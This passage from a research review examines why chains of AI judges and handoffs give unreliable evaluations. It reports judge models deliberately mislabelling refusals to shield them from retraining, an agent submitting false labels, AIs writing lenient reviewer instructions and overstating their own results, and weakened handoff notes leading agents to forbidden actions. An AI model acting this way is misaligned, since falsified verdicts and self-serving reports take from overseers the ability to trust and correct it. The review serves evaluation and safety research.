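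Some of these shared errors may come from the human ratings or the rubric rather than from the judges. Human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors for which the study had several ratings. In another case, two of three raters gave the top mark for accuracy to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply, and every judge marked it down, apparently with good reason. The raters may also have followed conventions that the rubric left out. For essays by English learners, the rubric described the top level as "native-like", while the trained raters may have compared each essay with those of other learners. If so, judges that all read the same incomplete rubric will make the same mistake, and what looks like a shared execution error is a specification error. Rao and Callison-Burch say their data can't separate these explanations.

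Juries helped little. The middle verdict of the three language models was never more accurate than the best single judge, and it trailed that judge by up to 12.8 points. This comparison favours the single judge because the researchers identified the best one from the same cases, while in a real evaluation nobody knows in advance which judge will be most accurate.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families tended to make the same errors. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and 100 people had labelled each pair. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the majority verdict was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, the majority verdict would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine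 were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected from independent errors.

People disagreed about many of the pairs, which could exaggerate the problem, but the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on an ordinary preference test. A bigger panel would not solve this, because the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, any number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

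Repeated votes by one model can add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes by the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. At those correlations, five votes would count as 1.0 to 1.4 independent votes.

More varied judges add independent evidence but don't guarantee better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority verdict was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent that three of the leading models reached alone.

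Researchers can at least avoid treating different judges' votes on the same pair of responses as separate evidence. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, ten judges voted on 100 pairs. Counting the votes as 1,000 observations produced a statistically significant difference in 79 percent of repeated samples, compared with 52 percent when each pair counted once.

### Meaning lost in rewriting

A requirement can weaken as one instance rewrites it for the next. "Must include the alcohol warning" might become "should mention precautions", and a judge could then pass a summary that never mentions alcohol.

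Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loss in office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. One model instance reviews a request and finds a reason to stop, such as a missing approval. A second writes a handoff note, and a third chooses an action without seeing the full policy. In one example, the note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the third instance asks to send the document anyway.

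When the note carried the original restriction unchanged, no requirement weakened and no forbidden action followed. When the writer compressed the information over several steps, the restriction weakened or disappeared in 97.2 percent of notes, and 31.9 percent of runs ended in a forbidden action. Notes that left the next instance to deal with the approval weakened the restriction less often, in 76.7 percent of cases, but led to a forbidden action in 60.8 percent. The risk of a forbidden action evidently depends on the wording that remains as well as on how much information is lost.

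These rates are weak evidence about ordinary chains, because the researchers chose conditions likely to weaken a restriction and used one model call to simulate all the steps of the compression instead of passing the text through separate instances. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries that agents write for their own successors when they run out of context. Only 1.2 to 2.4 percent contained a restriction that the record contradicted, and 0.1 to 1.3 percent contained a permission that it contradicted. The study checked only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, and it looked for invented restrictions and permissions, whereas Sun and colleagues looked for weakened restrictions. Still, its results suggest that some faults of this kind are uncommon when conditions don't encourage them.

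Other results fall between these extremes or vary with the design. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Li and Wang in which the loss of policy facts rose from 0 percent with a single agent to 85 percent when a coordinating agent divided the work among others. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that handoff summaries keep facts but drop the limits on how the next agent may use them. A rubric writer could similarly keep a requirement but omit its exceptions.

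Two studies of repeated rewriting offer a way to test an evaluation chain for this. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) has models translate a document through several languages and back into the original, so that researchers can compare the first and last versions. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) sends varied texts through independent chains that repeat one instruction at every step. An evaluator could likewise pass a description of flattery through the chain several times and check whether "more than the work deserves" survives.

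### Accidental framing in instructions for reviewers

A model that writes instructions for a judge or reviewer can influence the verdict without changing any criterion. For example, "Confirm that this summary is ready to send" invites approval, while "List every requirement this summary fails" invites criticism.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), a researcher reported that when AIs launched their own reviewers, they sometimes wrote instructions that led to less serious or less critical reviews. The AIs' reports on their own work could also persuade a reviewer that they had achieved something when they had not. Reviewers missed cheating more often when their instructions didn't tell them to look for it, and sometimes missed it even when the instructions did.

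The post describes one person's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks that are hard to check, and doesn't report how often the instructions were biased. The author tentatively attributes the bias to a learned habit of playing down problems and doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging the work. The observation still gives researchers a reason not to let the instance that did the work write the reviewer's instructions.

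Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested framing by having three judges rate the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about how the scores would affect the model that wrote them. One version of the sentence said that low scores would lead to retraining, another that they would lead to permanent shutdown, and a third that high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The largest shift was in a judge based on DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1 percent of subtly harmful responses unsafe without the sentence and 23.3 percent after reading about the release. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of this judge's written reasoning.

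The direction of the effect is less certain than the researchers suggest. The 58 of 72 comparisons they report as showing leniency include some with no change. All three framings are also compared with the same run without the sentence, so if that run was unusually strict, every framing would look lenient. Repeating the unframed run would show how much of the shift is ordinary variation.

### Motivated distortion

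A judge may also change a verdict because of what it expects the verdict to cause. This *motivated distortion* differs from accidental framing, where the wording shifts the result without the model pursuing an outcome. Reversing the stated consequence helps to tell the two apart. In the experiment on safety ratings, both a threatened shutdown and a promised release tended to make judges more lenient. This looks more like a reaction to the mention of consequences than an attempt to bring about a particular one.

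*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of case studies published by Anthropic, found that judges' verdicts varied with what they were told would happen to the labelled transcripts. The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction, for example to help run a surveillance system. The rubric asked only whether the model had followed the instruction, so the right label was always "non-compliant". One version of the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train models out of such behaviour. Another said that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose.

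Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 calls with the first version and 16.7 percent with the second. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent. In some calls, the labeling model wrote that the other model had refused, then chose "compliant" to keep the refusal out of the negative training examples.

A vague rubric contributed to the errors. When the prompt didn't mention how developers would use the labels, Mythos Preview still gave wrong labels in 27.8 percent of calls, often arguing that a refusal complied with some higher instruction. A stricter rubric ruled out this argument. When that rubric was used with a prompt that did mention how developers would use the labels, wrong labels fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent of calls, but 75.6 percent of calls returned no valid label, mostly because Mythos Preview declined to give one. Of the 22 valid labels,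 6 were wrong, so discarding the refusals to label would still leave a badly distorted measurement.

A formal option to decline helped judges refuse without giving a false label. With the original rubric, Sonnet 4.6 still mislabelled 26.7 percent and Opus 4.8 16.7 percent.

The same distortion can affect a model that runs a whole test. Lynch and colleagues asked Petri's auditor to label the target after its audit, and told it that "non-compliant" models would lose their tendency to refuse. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 runs produced a wrong label. In another simulation, Opus 4.7, working as a coding agent, submitted false labels after reading how developers would use them.

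Judges from other developers were much less affected, at 1 to 14 percent in the first experiment. But the researchers had selected transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so this doesn't show that other models are more reliable in general. The reversal within each Claude model is stronger evidence, because the transcript and rubric stayed the same. Not telling the judge how the scores will be used is a sensible precaution, though it may infer this from other details in the prompt.

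### Finding the faulty stage

To find out where a wrong score came from, researchers need all the scenarios, rubrics, transcripts and verdicts, along with the prompts, model versions and settings that produced them. They can then replace one stage and keep the rest fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this with rubrics, Bloom's developers with scenario writers and rollout agents, and Yuan and colleagues with the parts of a test.

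Here is an invented example. A chain reports flattery in 40 of 100 conversations, and the researcher suspects that this is too high.

| Change | Kept fixed | New rate | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the judge again | Transcripts, rubric | 41% | The judge is consistent |
| Use a rubric written by people | Transcripts, judge | 24% | The generated rubric accounts for much of the rate |
| Have people apply the generated rubric | Transcripts, rubric | 38% | The judge applies the rubric much as people do |
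| Generate new scenarios | Rubric, judge | 43% | No sign of large differences between sets |
| Use scenarios written by people | Rubric, judge | 29% | The generated scenarios may draw out more flattery |

The first three checks take little effort because they reuse the transcripts. The last two need new conversations, which makes them less precise. The standard error of the difference between 40 and 29 percent is about 7 points, even before counting variation between sets of scenarios, so this gap could be due to chance. The researcher would need more scenarios to find out. If each scenario has its own rubric, a new scenario also needs a new rubric, and the test no longer isolates one stage.

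A good final result doesn't prove that the earlier stages worked. Sun and colleagues replayed 64 saved handoff notes, most of them damaged, and 85.2 percent of runs ended in a forbidden action. Restoring the full restriction to the notes cut the rate to zero. Telling the last instance to check for authorisation cut it to 1.6 percent but didn't repair the notes, so another instance that relied on them without that instruction could still go wrong. In an evaluation, a strong judge may likewise make up for a poor rubric that later misleads a weaker judge.

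Changing one stage at a time can also mislead when two faults offset each other. Suppose a rubric is too strict and the judge is too lenient, and together they give the right verdict 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that correcting only the rubric lowers this to 75 percent, correcting only the judge lowers it to 70, and correcting both raises it to 92. A researcher who tested each change only separately would reject both, but testing them together as well would show the improvement.

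If a version written by people gives a different result, the researcher still has to read the cases where the verdicts changed and decide which version is right.
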